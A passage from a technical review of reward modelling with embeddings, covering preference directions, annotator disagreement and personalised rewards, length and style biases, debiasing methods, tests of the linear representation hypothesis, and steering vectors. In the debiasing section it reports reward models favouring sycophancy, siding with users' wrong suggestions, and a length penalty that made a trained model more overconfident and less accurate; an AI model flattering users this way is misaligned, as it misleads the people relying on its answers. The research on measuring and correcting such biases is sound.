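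The main change was that the new network could process both images together. Zhu and colleagues give the example of one image winning because its text is legible and the other's is not. The improvement isn't evidence that preferences depend on the prompt, because the network that scored images separately also took the prompt as input. Its inputs included the product of the prompt and each image, and subtracting two such products gives t ⊙ (a − b).

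The network also loses a useful property. Nothing in its inputs guarantees that swapping the images reverses the prediction, whereas subtracting two scores does.

The table shows where the improvement came from. For comparison, it includes the average agreement of a single designer with the panel's majority.

| Designers' votes | Images scored separately | Images scored together | Single designer |
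|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.677 | 0.653 | 1.000 |
| 4–1 | 0.564 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| 3–2 | 0.558 | 0.602 | 0.600 |
| All pairs | 0.583 | 0.611 | 0.741 |

The new network did better on pairs where designers disagreed and slightly worse where they all agreed. This is odd, because unanimous pairs should have the clearest signal. If the network lacked information about what designers were judging, adding the criterion to the prompt should have helped, but it lowered accuracy to 0.586. The best off-the-shelf model reached 0.543, lower than any of these networks.

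In Movva and colleagues' tests, the prompt added little beyond the response on most datasets. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they removed the part of their hybrid model that adjusts the cyclic score to the prompt. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points in three settings and rose by 0.4 points in the fourth. Their hidden states already reflected the prompt, so the adjustment had less to add.

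### Disagreement between people

Suppose two groups of equal size have exactly opposite tastes. Whenever one group contributes the difference vector z, the other contributes −z, so the mean difference is zero. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the model predicts 50% for every comparison. If the groups instead make up 60% and 40% of the annotators, the mean difference has the same direction as it would for the larger group alone, but a fifth of the length. The fitted model therefore ranks outputs as the larger group would.

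*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the more popular answer disappoints 49% of users every time. Choosing between the answers in proportion to their popularity disappoints everyone about half the time. A system with access to each user's preference could satisfy every user.

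Fitting a separate direction for each person would require too much data, since each direction has thousands of coordinates. LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, assumes that everyone's direction is a mixture of a few shared ones:

w = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + k_Bw_B.

The method learns the shared directions w₁ to w_B and each person's weights k from many people's labelled choices. For a new person, it keeps the directions fixed and learns only the weights. With five shared directions, that leaves four free numbers to learn, because the weights must add up to 1, compared with 4,096 for a full direction.

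LoRe's weights also cannot be negative, so it needs two shared directions, pointing in roughly opposite ways, to represent both people who like jokes and people who dislike them. Decomposed Reward Models similarly keep both ends of each principal component. Unlike PCA, LoRe also uses information about who made each choice.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on the frozen embeddings of an existing reward model. The table shows accuracy (%) for people not in the training data.

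| Data | Labelled pairs per new person | Existing reward model | One shared direction | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, very diverse tastes | 9 | 76.1 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| Simulated users, more similar tastes | 9 | 83.7 | 93.1 | 96.1 |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | about 4 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 71.0 |

The simulation favours LoRe because each simulated user's preferences were a weighted mixture of ten reward models' scores, which is the structure LoRe assumes. The test pairs were also easy, since each compared a user's favourite of eight responses with their least favourite. The Reddit result is better evidence because it comes from real annotators. LoRe led by 2.4 points on that data, but only 20 new people took part and each had to label 50 pairs.

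The PRISM result is hard to believe because LoRe gained 10 points over a shared direction with only four choices per person, far more than it gained with 50 on Reddit. The formatting error that Eldagla and colleagues found in LoRe's code may not explain this figure, because it gave an accuracy of about 98%, not 71%. But LoRe's advantage disappeared when they corrected the error, so there is little reason to rely on the published result.

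Barreto and colleagues propose a very similar method. They learn a set of reward features from many people's choices, then freeze the features and fit a new person's coefficients from a few examples. In their experiments with language models, the method's advantage over a non-personalised model grew with the number of annotators and how much they disagreed.

They also work out how the reliability of a reward model depends on who provided the data. Suppose m annotators each label n pairs. For a given model and large m, their bound on the gap between its average loss on these labels and its true average loss is approximately

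√((2g/m)(V₁/n + V₂)),

where g depends only on the required level of confidence. V₁ measures how much the loss varies between one person's choices, and V₂ how much the average loss varies between people. More labels per person reduce only the first part. If the number of annotators stays fixed, V₂ leaves an error that no amount of extra labelling can remove.

For a fixed budget, the bound is therefore lowest when every label comes from a different person. Personalisation, however, requires estimating each person's coefficients, and a single choice per person gives very little information about them. The bound measures how well the data represent the population, not how many choices are needed to learn one person's taste.

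Personal directions can also remove some cycles. The three people in the Condorcet example have consistent rankings, and three directions 120 degrees apart can represent them exactly, even though those directions average to zero. The cycle returns only if a system has to give all three people the same answer.

People with different tastes can still produce a low rate of cycles. If three designers rank the images one way and two rank them in the opposite order, the majority's preferences contain no cycle. The low rates that Zhu and colleagues found therefore do not rule out factions with different preferences, although they conclude from these rates that the designers did not belong to any. Comparing individual designers is a better way to look for such groups. When Zhu and colleagues did this, they found that one designer in each panel of five consistently agreed least with the others.

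## Telling preference apart from wording, style and length

A fitted direction can be wrong even when everyone wants the same thing, because the difference vector also encodes length, formatting and anything else that correlates with the preference in the data. Ordinary held-out pairs can't reveal that a direction relies on these features. The error shows up only in pairs where, for example, the better-formatted answer is the less accurate one. Such pairs are rare in ordinary data, so researchers have started to build them.

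### Shared opinions and shared wording

Blair and colleagues give the most detailed account of this problem, though they study people's opinions rather than chatbot answers. Participants on online deliberation platforms such as Polis and Remesh write statements and vote on each other's. Embeddings could help group like-minded people and predict their votes, but only if a person's text is embedded closer to statements they would endorse than to ones they would reject.

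The test data came from 11 datasets with 1,462 participants, on topics such as abortion, Brexit and campus protests. Each test item is a triplet made up of something the participant wrote (the anchor), a statement they rated higher and one they rated lower. If the embeddings a, p and n all have length 1, cosine similarity gets the triplet right when

a · p − a · n = a · (p − n) > 0.

This is the linear score from the earlier sections, where p − n is the difference vector z and the participant's own text replaces a fitted w.

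Blair and colleagues assume that wording and style lie at right angles to the few dimensions that carry a person's stance. Marking the stance part S and the rest T, the margin splits into

a · z = a_S · z_S + a_T · z_T.

The difference between two outputs' embeddings contains a preference part and nuisance variation, such as differences in wording, style and length. Cosine similarity gives both equal weight, although only the preference part should count.

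In natural data, similar stance and similar wording tend to occur together, because people who share a stance often share a vocabulary. Participants approved of the fifth of statements most similar to their own text 15 to 20 percentage points more often than they approved of the least similar fifth. Either shared stance or shared wording could explain this difference.

### Setting stance against wording

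To separate stance from wording, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each real anchor as a match, which keeps the stance but changes the wording, and a distractor, which keeps most of the wording but reverses the stance. They made 875 of these sets of three, which they call hard triplets. They then retrained each embedding model on separate, synthetic hard triplets. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after retraining, where guessing would give 50%.

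| Embedding model | Natural, before | Hard, before | Natural, after | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 | 68.6 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 | 63.0 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 6.3 | 61.1 | 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 | 8.2 | 58.6 | 27.4 |

Before retraining, BGE-large placed the reversed statement closer to the anchor about 94% of the time. The hard triplets show that wording outweighs stance when the two conflict sharply. They don't establish Blair and colleagues' stronger conclusion that cosine's success on natural data comes almost entirely from the nuisance part. The rewrites are extreme, and few real statements differ so much in how many words they share with the anchor, so stance may still contribute to the natural rankings.

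The case for retraining rests on a short proof. If the nuisance part has weight λ, the margin is a_S · z_S + λ a_T · z_T, and cosine similarity has λ = 1. If wording favours the distractor on average when the stance parts are held fixed, the Bradley–Terry loss rises as λ increases from zero. Because the loss is convex in λ, it keeps rising up to λ = 1, so any weight with 0 ≤ λ < 1 gives a lower loss than cosine similarity.

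The same calculation shows that retraining can go too far, because the loss keeps falling as λ drops below zero. A negative λ would penalise statements for sharing the anchor's words. Blair and colleagues therefore stop training early, after 46 steps on 750 triplets for sentence-T5-XL.

The natural data test the retrained models better, because GPT-4o wrote both the training triplets and the hard test triplets from the same instructions. On the natural data, sentence-T5-XL's accuracy rose by a modest 2.0 points on average across 442 test participants. It rose for 52% of them and fell for 31%.

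Training on triplets in which wording and stance agree also helped, though less. With these triplets, sentence-T5-XL scored 64.3% on natural data and 71.1% on hard triplets under one set of training settings, and 67.0% and 59.3% under another. Part of the gain on hard triplets therefore comes from training on stance at all, and the rest from using triplets in which wording and stance conflict.

### Reading stance out of frozen embeddings

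When votes on a topic are available, a simpler method works better. Blair and colleagues leave sentence-T5-XL frozen and learn a linear map L that reduces each embedding to 20 coordinates. The score of statement x for a person who wrote a is

−‖La − Lx‖².

This is an ideal-point model in which the person's own text supplies the ideal point. It was fitted separately to each dataset and reached 77.6% accuracy on natural data and 81.1% on hard triplets, none of which it was trained on. About 50 labelled triplets per topic were enough for it to match the retrained model on natural data. Combining the two methods raised accuracy on hard triplets to 87.4%.

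The frozen embeddings evidently contained stance, but cosine similarity gave it too little weight. The result on hard triplets is more convincing than the natural accuracy. Blair and colleagues split the data by participant, and three of the surveys had only five to ten statements each, so the map could improve its natural accuracy by learning which statements are popular. That knowledge would not help with newly written statements.

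They then relaxed their assumptions one at a time.

| Score | Natural (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after one linear map | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Distance after a nonlinear map | 73.5 | 66.5 |
| Distance after separate linear maps for the person's text and the statement | 77.0 | 73.7 |
| Inner product after one linear map | 77.9 | 73.3 |

The nonlinear map, a small neural network, did worse on both tests, probably because it overfitted. This supports a linear map as the practical choice with this much data, but doesn't prove that stance is exactly linear in the embedding. The other two alternatives scored almost the same as the original on natural data but more than 7 points lower on hard triplets. A developer with only natural test data would have had no reason to prefer the original.

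### Why the inner product falls behind

The distance score differs from the inner product by a term for the squared length of Lx. Blair and colleagues suggest that this length may encode how good a statement is. Two findings count against this explanation. First, the inner product does worse than the distance score only when comparing two rewrites of the same text, but quality should matter more on natural data, where statements vary widely. Second, in their own breakdown of the hard triplets, the length term is mostly small and favours the distractor in nine of the 11 datasets.

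A different explanation starts from what all the texts have in common. Write c for the average embedding, so that a = c + a′ and x = c + x′. In the distance, c cancels. The inner product instead becomes

La · Lx = Lc · Lx′ + La′ · Lx′ + (terms that are equal for every statement).

The term Lc · Lx′ is a fixed preference direction shared by everyone. On natural data it can capture which statements are broadly popular, which may make up for the missing length term. On hard triplets, popularity doesn't affect which rewrite matches the anchor, so the term can only reduce accuracy. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, subtracting c before fitting should make the inner product more accurate on hard triplets and less accurate on natural ones.

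### What carries over to AI outputs

The percentages don't transfer to chatbot answers, because a comparison between two answers has no anchor text and because a fitted w, unlike cosine similarity, can learn to ignore wording if it has suitable training pairs. It is still true for chatbot answers that test pairs from the same source as the training pairs can't show which part of z the predictions depend on, and that a poor score doesn't mean the embedding lacks the information.

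In HH-RLHF, chosen and rejected responses differ little on average in the most obvious nuisance features. Oprea and Bâra found that chosen responses were longer by 16 characters, or about three words. Refusal rates were almost the same for both, at around 72–73%, and so were politeness and similarity to the prompt. Some of this similarity may be an artefact, because the measurements seem to cover whole conversations, including the turns that the two responses in a pair share. Larger biases could also cancel out in the average, for instance if people favour long answers to some prompts and short ones to others.

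Oprea and Bâra nonetheless report that the best text model's pairwise accuracy rose from 72% to 83% when they added length, toxicity, refusal and similarity as features, which they attribute to interactions between features. The 83% figure is hard to believe because Galatolo and Beloucif put agreement between annotators on this dataset at about 63%. If that is right, even a perfect model of the annotators could match a single annotator's label on at most (1 + √(2 × 0.63 − 1))/2, or about 76%, of pairs. Information about the labels may have leaked into the test.

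### Length bias in both directions

Trained reward models have clearer biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. Padding should not affect how often a reward model ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one.

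An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at ranking the correct answer higher when answers were of normal length, but did so much more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models penalised padding instead, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

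To remove the bias, Fein and colleagues compute the average difference between the hidden states of padded and concise answers, scale it to length 1, and call it p. They then replace each hidden state h with h − (p · h)p. With a linear reward head, this is the same as editing the preference direction:

w′ = w − (w · p)p.

The edited direction is perpendicular to p, so a difference along p no longer affects the score. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

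The same method reduced a bias against answers that begin with an expression of doubt, but it failed on sycophancy. On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, the models still sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Projection could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Removing a direction works only if that direction encodes the unwanted quality and little of the wanted one.

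*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the reward head in a similar way. It learns features for named attributes, such as length, formatting and confidence, from difference vectors and controlled rewrites. It then estimates the direction in which the hidden state varies with each feature and reduces the part of w along that direction. For a new dataset, it uses the responses and their scores, without preference labels, to choose which attributes to correct.

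The largest gain was on chatbot comparisons in which people had chosen the response without the advantage in length and formatting. Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is only chance level. The choice of test pairs also favors the method. Relying on style favors the wrong response in every pair, so almost any reduction in that reliance would raise the score, including one that ignored style people wanted. Accuracy rose on two other bias benchmarks as well, from 52.5% to 60.8% and from 67.0% to 73.9%.

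### Controls and counterfactual pairs

A developer can also account for length during training. Movva and colleagues included word count in their regression. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes a related method called ODIN, which splits the reward into a quality part and a length part and discards the length part. *CoLD* (2025) subtracts an estimated length effect from models that score the steps of mathematical reasoning.

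Adding word count to a regression on whole embeddings may not remove the effect of length, because the embeddings can encode length too. The fitted w can then still score longer outputs higher through z, even though word count has its own coefficient. Controls also cover only the features the developer thought to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, but other habits of style could still go uncontrolled.

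Counterfactual pairs reduce the need for such a list. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues have a language model improve or degrade one aspect of an answer, such as its factuality, while changing as little else as possible. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model to score answers on the aspects that should matter. They also attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. For a linear score, the loss on a tie is lowest when w · z = 0. Since neither answer is relevant to the new question, the remaining differences between them are mostly style, and training on the tie reduces the effect of style on the score.

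Labelling the two responses a tie when they are paired with an unrelated question only works if the embedding reflects the prompt. If only the response is embedded, z is the same for both questions, so the tie contradicts the original label. Srivastava and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning whole reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%, with the largest gains in safety.

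### Corrections that create another bias

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty for length. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also expressed more confidence in its answers (0.84 on average, up from 0.80), and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither problem.

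The normal-distribution example from the section on training helps to explain this. There, training shifts the average response by Cw/β, where C is the covariance of the reference model's responses. Lowering the weight on length by κ changes the shift in confidence by

−κ · cov(length, confidence) / β.

Expressions of doubt make an answer longer and less confident, so this covariance is likely to be negative, and penalising length then raises confidence.

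The covariance is a property of the language model being trained, not of the test pairs, so a benchmark can miss the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of outputs, even one that uses the true reward, can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers quality. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported enough to rule out such a shift.

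They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two different language models, and tracking length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. Liu and colleagues do part of this. Training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on an uncorrected reward lengthened its answers from 274 to 331 words. Training on the corrected reward lengthened them only to 285 words, and another language model judged these shorter answers to be better and less sycophantic. Their main training results don't include confidence, which is where the length penalty caused harm.

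### When style is the preference

Blair and colleagues want to know which statements a person would endorse, so wording is a nuisance for them. But someone choosing between two chatbot answers may care about the wording itself. A user who asks for a short reply has a real preference about length, and Movva and colleagues found that people disagree more about lists versus paragraphs than about any other feature in the study. Removing the embedding directions for wording, length and format would make a reward model worse.

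In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) treat clarity, conciseness, format and tone as preferences to keep. They worry that repeated training rounds exaggerate the most popular features. Their method predicts which features suit each prompt, adds them to the model's instructions, and keeps the overall mix of features close to that in the original human data. With this method, responses were also less prone to growing longer, although it doesn't target length.

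Length is harder to classify because it can be both wanted and misleading. A longer answer may contain more useful detail, so removing everything that correlates with length would also remove some of the quality. Fein and colleagues therefore count length as a bias only when it changes the reward while correctness stays the same, and especially when it puts a wrong answer ahead of a right one.

Matters of taste have no correct answer, but a developer could still hold the content fixed by showing people the same answer as a list and as paragraphs and asking which they prefer. If the preference for lists in the original data disappears in these pairs, the lists there probably tended to come with something else that people preferred. If it remains, a reward model should keep it.

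## Testing whether preferences lie along straight lines in embedding space

Controlled pairs help a developer find out whether a direction tracks a preference or only the style that usually comes with it. Whether any direction could track a preference depends on the linear representation hypothesis, a name researchers use for at least three different claims.

### Three claims called "linear"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims, which they call measurement, subspace and intervention. Measurement, or linear readout, means that a linear rule can read a property from an embedding. For preferences, this means that some fixed w makes w · z positive for nearly every pair, where z is the preferred output's embedding minus the other's. Subspace is a stronger claim, that the property has a constant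 shift, so changing only that property moves every embedding by about the same vector v. Intervention, or steering, means that adding v to a model's hidden states makes its outputs show more of the property.

A constant shift v guarantees a linear readout, because any direction w with w · v > 0 ranks every such pair correctly. The reverse is not true. Suppose three changes in the same property shift the embedding by (1, 5), (1, −5) and (1, 0). The direction (1, 0) ranks all three pairs correctly, but the shifts point in very different directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same point about image models, where a linear rule can separate two classes that have no consistent direction between them. Neither a constant shift nor a linear readout guarantees that steering will work, because later layers may not use the information that a linear rule can read.

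The methods in this report depend on different claims, so they need different tests.

| Claim | Method that needs it | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | Fitting one preference direction | Accuracy on held-out pairs and on other datasets | The same fit with shuffled labels |
| Constant shift | Adding the embedding of feedback | Agreement among difference vectors from counterfactual pairs | Differences between randomly matched texts |
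| Steering | Adding a vector to hidden states | Change in the model's outputs | Random vectors of the same length |

Decomposed Reward Models need a linear readout too, but they also need the useful directions to be perpendicular, which a linear readout does not require. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) gives an example in which two features overlap and linear rules still read both perfectly. For instance, suppose that detail adds (1, 0) to an embedding and accuracy adds (1, 1). The rule (1, −1) responds only to detail, and (0, 1) only to accuracy. Neither the two features nor the two rules are perpendicular, so principal components, which always are, cannot match either pair.

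### Testing for a linear readout

The basic test is how accurately w predicts the chosen output in held-out pairs. To get a baseline, a developer can swap the chosen and rejected outputs in a random half of the training pairs, refit w, and test it on the original held-out labels. Over many repetitions, the accuracy should average about 50%. The spread is more informative than the average because it shows how often chance produces a given accuracy. If most of the test pairs resemble each other, chance may often produce 60%.

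Testing w on another dataset checks whether it depends on the habits of one group of annotators or one set of chatbots. But a drop in accuracy doesn't show that preferences are nonlinear. For example, LMArena visitors and HH-RLHF annotators have conflicting preferences about unsafe requests, so a direction that captured either preference perfectly would fail on the other dataset. Fitting each dataset separately would show whether both preferences are linear but point in different directions.

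A test can also fail because it looks for the wrong property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a language model trained on Othello game records. In early work, researchers used linear rules to read from the model's hidden states whether a square held a black or a white piece, with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when they instead read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. Similarly, it may be hard to read linearly whether a response is "better" but easy to read whether it is "closer to what the user asked for in this prompt".

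### How word analogies misled

Much of the early evidence for constant shifts came from word analogies like the one with "king" and "queen". The test takes three words, such as "France", "Paris" and "China", and computes

"Paris" − "France" + "China".

The analogy counts as solved if the word nearest to the result by cosine similarity is "Beijing". Most studies don't allow any of the three input words as an answer.

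Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed how much the results depend on excluding the input words. When those words were allowed, the shifted vector was still nearest to its starting word ("China" in this example) in 93% of cases, and nearest to the second word ("Paris") in another 5%. Excluding the input words hides this failure, because the right answer is often the starting word's nearest neighbour anyway.

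Linzen also tried methods that ignore or reverse the shift. On one set of word vectors, the standard method solved 60% of analogies, and returning the starting word's nearest neighbour solved 24%. For plurals, such as "banana" and "bananas", the nearest neighbour was right 70% of the time, and even moving in the opposite direction worked 45% of the time. A constant shift should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy on common capitals fell from 90% to 53% when Linzen reversed the questions.

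*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) instead compared the difference vectors with each other. Their cosine similarities were small but generally positive. This alone doesn't establish a constant shift, because word vectors for countries tend to lie in one region and those for capitals in another. "Beijing" minus "France" would then point in roughly the same direction as "Paris" minus "China", even though both pairs are mismatched.

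Fournier and colleagues re-matched the words at random within each relation and checked whether the differences between word vectors pointed in more similar directions for the true pairs than for the mismatched ones. Several standard word embeddings passed this test. Word vectors encode some relations as directions, but much less cleanly than scores on analogy tests had suggested.

The same control works for preference pairs. A developer can match each chosen response with a rejected response to a different prompt and compare the new difference vectors with the originals. Re-matching leaves the mean difference unchanged, because it always equals the average chosen embedding minus the average rejected one. A clear mean difference therefore doesn't show that individual pairs share a shift.

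Park and colleagues ran a related test on the output vectors of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using word pairs for 27 concepts, such as male to female and English to French. They checked how closely each pair's difference aligned with the average difference for the other pairs in that concept. The true pairs were much better aligned than random pairs of words for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. Random pairs are a weaker control than re-matched pairs because they don't rule out the effect of countries and capitals lying in separate regions.

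Tests on single words are also hard to extend to preferences. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a concept like truthfulness has no matching pairs of tokens, and the same is true of "a better answer". A test on AI outputs would need counterfactual pairs of longer texts. Rewrites that improve one aspect of an answer, like those Srivastava and colleagues used for training, would be a natural choice.

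### Why low cosines do not rule out a preference direction

Difference vectors from real preference pairs may look almost unrelated to each other even when a linear readout predicts the preferences very well. Suppose embeddings have 1,536 coordinates, as in Movva and colleagues' work, and every difference vector is the sum of a shared shift s of length 0.1 and random noise of length 1 spread evenly over all the dimensions.

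The cosine between a difference vector and s is then about 0.1 on average, or an angle of 84 degrees. Between two difference vectors it is about 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero in any single comparison. But the shift adds 0.1 to the score along s, and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of only 1/√1,536, or about 0.026. A pair gets the wrong sign only if the noise is almost four standard deviations below zero, so the ranking is right more than 99.9% of the time. The ranking can be this accurate despite the low cosine because noise in all 1,536 dimensions lengthens the vector and lowers the cosine, but only the noise along s affects the score.

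Even an approximate direction can rank pairs accurately. The mean of 100 such difference vectors has a cosine similarity of only about 0.71 with s, but it still ranks about 99.7% of new pairs correctly.

Real noise is unlikely to be spread so evenly. If it were confined to 50 dimensions that included the direction of s, its standard deviation along s would be about 0.14, and only 76% of pairs would be ranked correctly. The average cosine would still be about 0.1. A low cosine can therefore occur with either good or mediocre accuracy, so accuracy has to be measured directly.

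Low cosines are a more serious problem for adding feedback. In the example, the chosen output's embedding is about 1.005 away from the rejected one's, and adding s to the rejected one reduces the distance only to 1. Yang and colleagues' alignment accuracy could still be high in this case. If the pairs differ in just one property, there should be little noise, so low cosines would be evidence against a constant shift.

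### What a change of coordinates preserves

Cosines have another weakness, which is that they depend on the coordinates of the embedding space. Suppose a developer multiplies every embedding by an invertible matrix A, which might stretch some coordinates and mix others. Each difference vector z becomes Az. If w was the best direction before, the developer can now use w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, which gives

w′ · (Az) = wᵀA⁻¹Az = w · z.

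Every prediction stays the same, and so does the best accuracy that any linear rule can reach.

Rescaling the coordinates changes both the cosines between vectors and the principal components. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but stretching the first coordinate tenfold turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. If length has a variance of 4 and tone a variance of 0.04, and the two are uncorrelated, the first principal component is length. Multiplying the tone coordinate by 100 raises its variance to 400, and the first component becomes tone.

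*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. The three estimators of a preference direction can be checked the same way, by replacing z with Az. The covariance-corrected mean, Σ⁻¹E[z], becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹E[z], so it ranks every pair as before. The plain mean becomes AE[z], which is still the correct average shift but generally gives different rankings when used as w. Penalised logistic regression also changes, because its penalty depends on the length of w.

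This problem also affects embeddings that nobody has deliberately rescaled. A language model's predictions depend only on the dot products between its last hidden state and its output vectors. Multiplying the output vectors by A and the hidden states by (Aᵀ)⁻¹ leaves these products unchanged. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so its value is the same in both sets of coordinates.

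The training process may still favour some coordinates. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can lead models to represent independent concepts in almost perpendicular directions. General text-embedding models trained using cosine similarity are also a different case, because most changes of coordinates would affect their training objective.

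Yao and colleagues accept that the cosines in one trained model are facts about that model, but they object to treating them as facts about what models learn in general without checking that they stay the same across training runs. A linear readout is safer in this respect. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that make the same predictions or in none.

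### An inner product that does not depend on the coordinates

To get meaningful angles, Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product, which is one example of an inner product. They want concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, to be perpendicular. Their inner product for two directions a and b among the output vectors is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b,

where γ is the output vector of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of these vectors. Multiplying all the output vectors by A turns Cov(γ) into A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the matrices cancel. Angles measured in this way are therefore the same in any coordinates.

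The formula assumes that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a random word is French is little help in predicting whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption still leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set all of them to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing the values.

The same matrix converts a direction for reading a concept into a vector for steering it. If g is the average difference between output vectors for a concept, g can be used to read the concept from the last hidden state, and adding Cov(γ)⁻¹g to that state steers the concept. Park and colleagues tested this on the words "Long live the". Adding a large enough multiple of the male-to-female vector changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen". The vector did not affect the choice between "king" and "King" in similar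 contexts, which suggests that it changed gender without changing capitalisation.

The conversion matters for any developer who fits a preference direction and then steers with it. A fitted w and a shift v are both lists of numbers of the same length, but Yao and colleagues point out that they transform differently under a change of coordinates A: w becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, while v becomes Av. A developer who adds w directly to a hidden state is therefore choosing an inner product, usually without noticing.

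Under Park and colleagues' inner product, most of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular, apart from related groups such as verb forms. This is weaker support than it seems, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found the same pattern almost everywhere, including where it should not appear. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and Lee and colleagues cite work showing that rescaling by the inverse covariance can produce this result on its own. The formula's independence of coordinates doesn't rely on this evidence.

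A developer could define a similar inner product for preferences by using the covariance of the difference vectors. But rescaling by that covariance would make the difference vectors vary equally in every direction, so PCA could no longer rank directions by variance.

### What predicts whether steering works

Testing steering requires intervening on the model, and the results vary a lot between behaviours. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering on 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each targeting one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, Braun averaged 250 difference vectors from layer 13 of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, added the average to the model's hidden states, and measured how the preference between the two answers changed on 500 other questions.

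Steering worked on average, but it moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. A random vector should move about half of the answers the wrong way, because it is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. For the least steerable behaviours, the steering vector was therefore no more reliable than a random one.

Two properties of the training data predicted how well steering worked: agreement, which is the average cosine between each difference vector and the steering vector, and how clearly the hidden states for the two kinds of answer separated along the steering vector. Both correlated statistically significantly with the size of the effect and with the share of answers that moved the wrong way.

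Agreement may be linked to the size of the effect partly because difference vectors that point in different directions cancel out and leave a shorter average, so adding that average changes the hidden states less. In the most steerable datasets, individual difference vectors were about twice as long as their average, compared with more than four times in the least steerable ones. The share of answers that moved the wrong way depends less on the average vector's length, so it is better evidence that agreement itself matters.

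*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended this to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. Steerability here means how much the preference between the two answers changes as the vector's multiplier increases. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance of the hidden states within the two groups of answers. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 across all the models and datasets.

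The table shows the correlations for this ratio and three other measures. Manifold capacity reflects how easily the two groups can be separated after projection onto a few random dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the difference vectors effectively occupy.

| Measure | Range across the six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
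| Agreement with the mean difference | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial data with a known true direction. In these data, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. They suggest that steering fails mainly when the mean difference misses the true direction. Braun's explanation is that some behaviours have no single direction to find. The artificial data can't be used to choose between these explanations, because they were built to contain a true direction.

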